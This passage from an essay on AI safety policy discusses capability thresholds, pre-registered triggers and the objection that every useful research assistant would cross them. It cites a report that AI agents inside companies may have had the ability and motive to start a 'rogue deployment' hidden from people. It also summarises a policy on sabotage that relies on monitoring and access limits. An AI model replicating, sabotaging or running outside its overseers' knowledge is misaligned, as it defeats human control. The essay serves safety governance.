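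When Anthropic replaced its fixed levels with a requirement to argue strongly for safety, Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company can always produce an argument that convinces itself if the matter is important enough to it. He returned to the point in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, after Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.2 fell short of its upper thresholds for biology and hacking. He asked what results would have changed that judgment, which a company could answer with a number if it had a trigger on record.

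A laboratory can fix a trigger for its next test and still revise it later. Anthropic's defence is that AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive. This has some merit, since its original replication tasks lasted about a year. But a laboratory could revise triggers only between tests, publish each change with a reason, and ask an outside body to approve any change that makes a trigger harder to reach.

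Some existing standards already cover part of this. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describe and justify their risk levels and the points at which they will run extra tests. They also estimate when they will have a model above the highest level they have reached so far, and record how and why they change their frameworks. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, companies state which results would rule an ability in or out. They also state what would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered this beforehand. STREAM covers only reporting, so a company could comply and still choose a bad threshold, but readers could see that it was bad.

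A good trigger is also specific. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. A threshold of "substantial planning ability" fails that standard. The laboratory could meet it by committing to remove the assistant's internet access within a week if the upper end of the assistant's estimated horizon exceeds 50 hours, measured on projects outside its training and in the best of three scaffolds.

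Barnett and Thiergart have doubts about evaluations but think results can serve as shared reference points in decisions about AI. A threshold can do this only if people know about it beforehand. Restricting a popular assistant the week before a deadline will be much easier for staff if their managers agreed to the threshold months earlier.

### If every useful assistant crosses

The most serious objection to using these markers is that any assistant good enough for alignment research will meet them, so the laboratory would learn nothing new from the result. *Safety Cases* supports this objection. It expects that AI able to automate half of all cognitive tasks could probably also replicate profitably on the internet, so it rates arguments from inability as weak for highly capable systems. Current agents may already be close. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies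 plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

Every useful assistant might trigger a marker for one of two reasons. The marker may measure a skill the job requires, as the replication test does. Narrow and dangerous assistants then pass at nearly the same rate, so passing barely changes the odds that an assistant is dangerous, and the laboratory should find a better test. Or every useful assistant may be dangerous, in which case the marker is working and the laboratory should take the precautions, however inconvenient. To find out which, the laboratory can test specialist models that do the same research. If they pass unfamiliar planning tests as often as general models do, the marker is probably poor or the specialists are less narrow than their developers think.

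A model that crosses a threshold need not be banned, though the objection also assumes it would be. Any good anaesthetic can kill, so hospitals control who may give it and monitor the patient. Anthropic's policy allows a model that reaches the research threshold to stay in use. The company recommends that any developer whose model reaches this threshold make a strong argument that the model won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has also committed to an outside review if it redacts its published risk report so heavily that readers can't judge the danger themselves. It suggests that earlier thresholds, with milder precautions, might be sensible too. A series of thresholds would be informative even if every assistant had crossed the lowest one.

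The objection applies to some jobs more than others. An assistant like Haklay and colleagues' one-pass interpreter doesn't need to be able to plan in unfamiliar fields. Chen and colleagues' teams needed more persistence, but people had chosen their goals and how they were scored. A laboratory that divides its research into jobs like these may be able to keep its assistants below the more worrying markers, though the research would go somewhat more slowly.

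The objection is probably right for an assistant that chooses its own questions and works alone for a month. This work takes planning, recovery from failure and judgment about unfamiliar problems, and an assistant with all of these is unlikely to fail every test of dangerous ability. In its policy's section on sabotage by AI systems, Anthropic anticipates a similar change. At first, a developer can argue mainly that its model isn't capable enough to carry out sabotage. As that becomes harder to argue, the developer also has to point to restrictions on what the model can access, monitoring of what it does, and evidence that it doesn't tend to deceive people.
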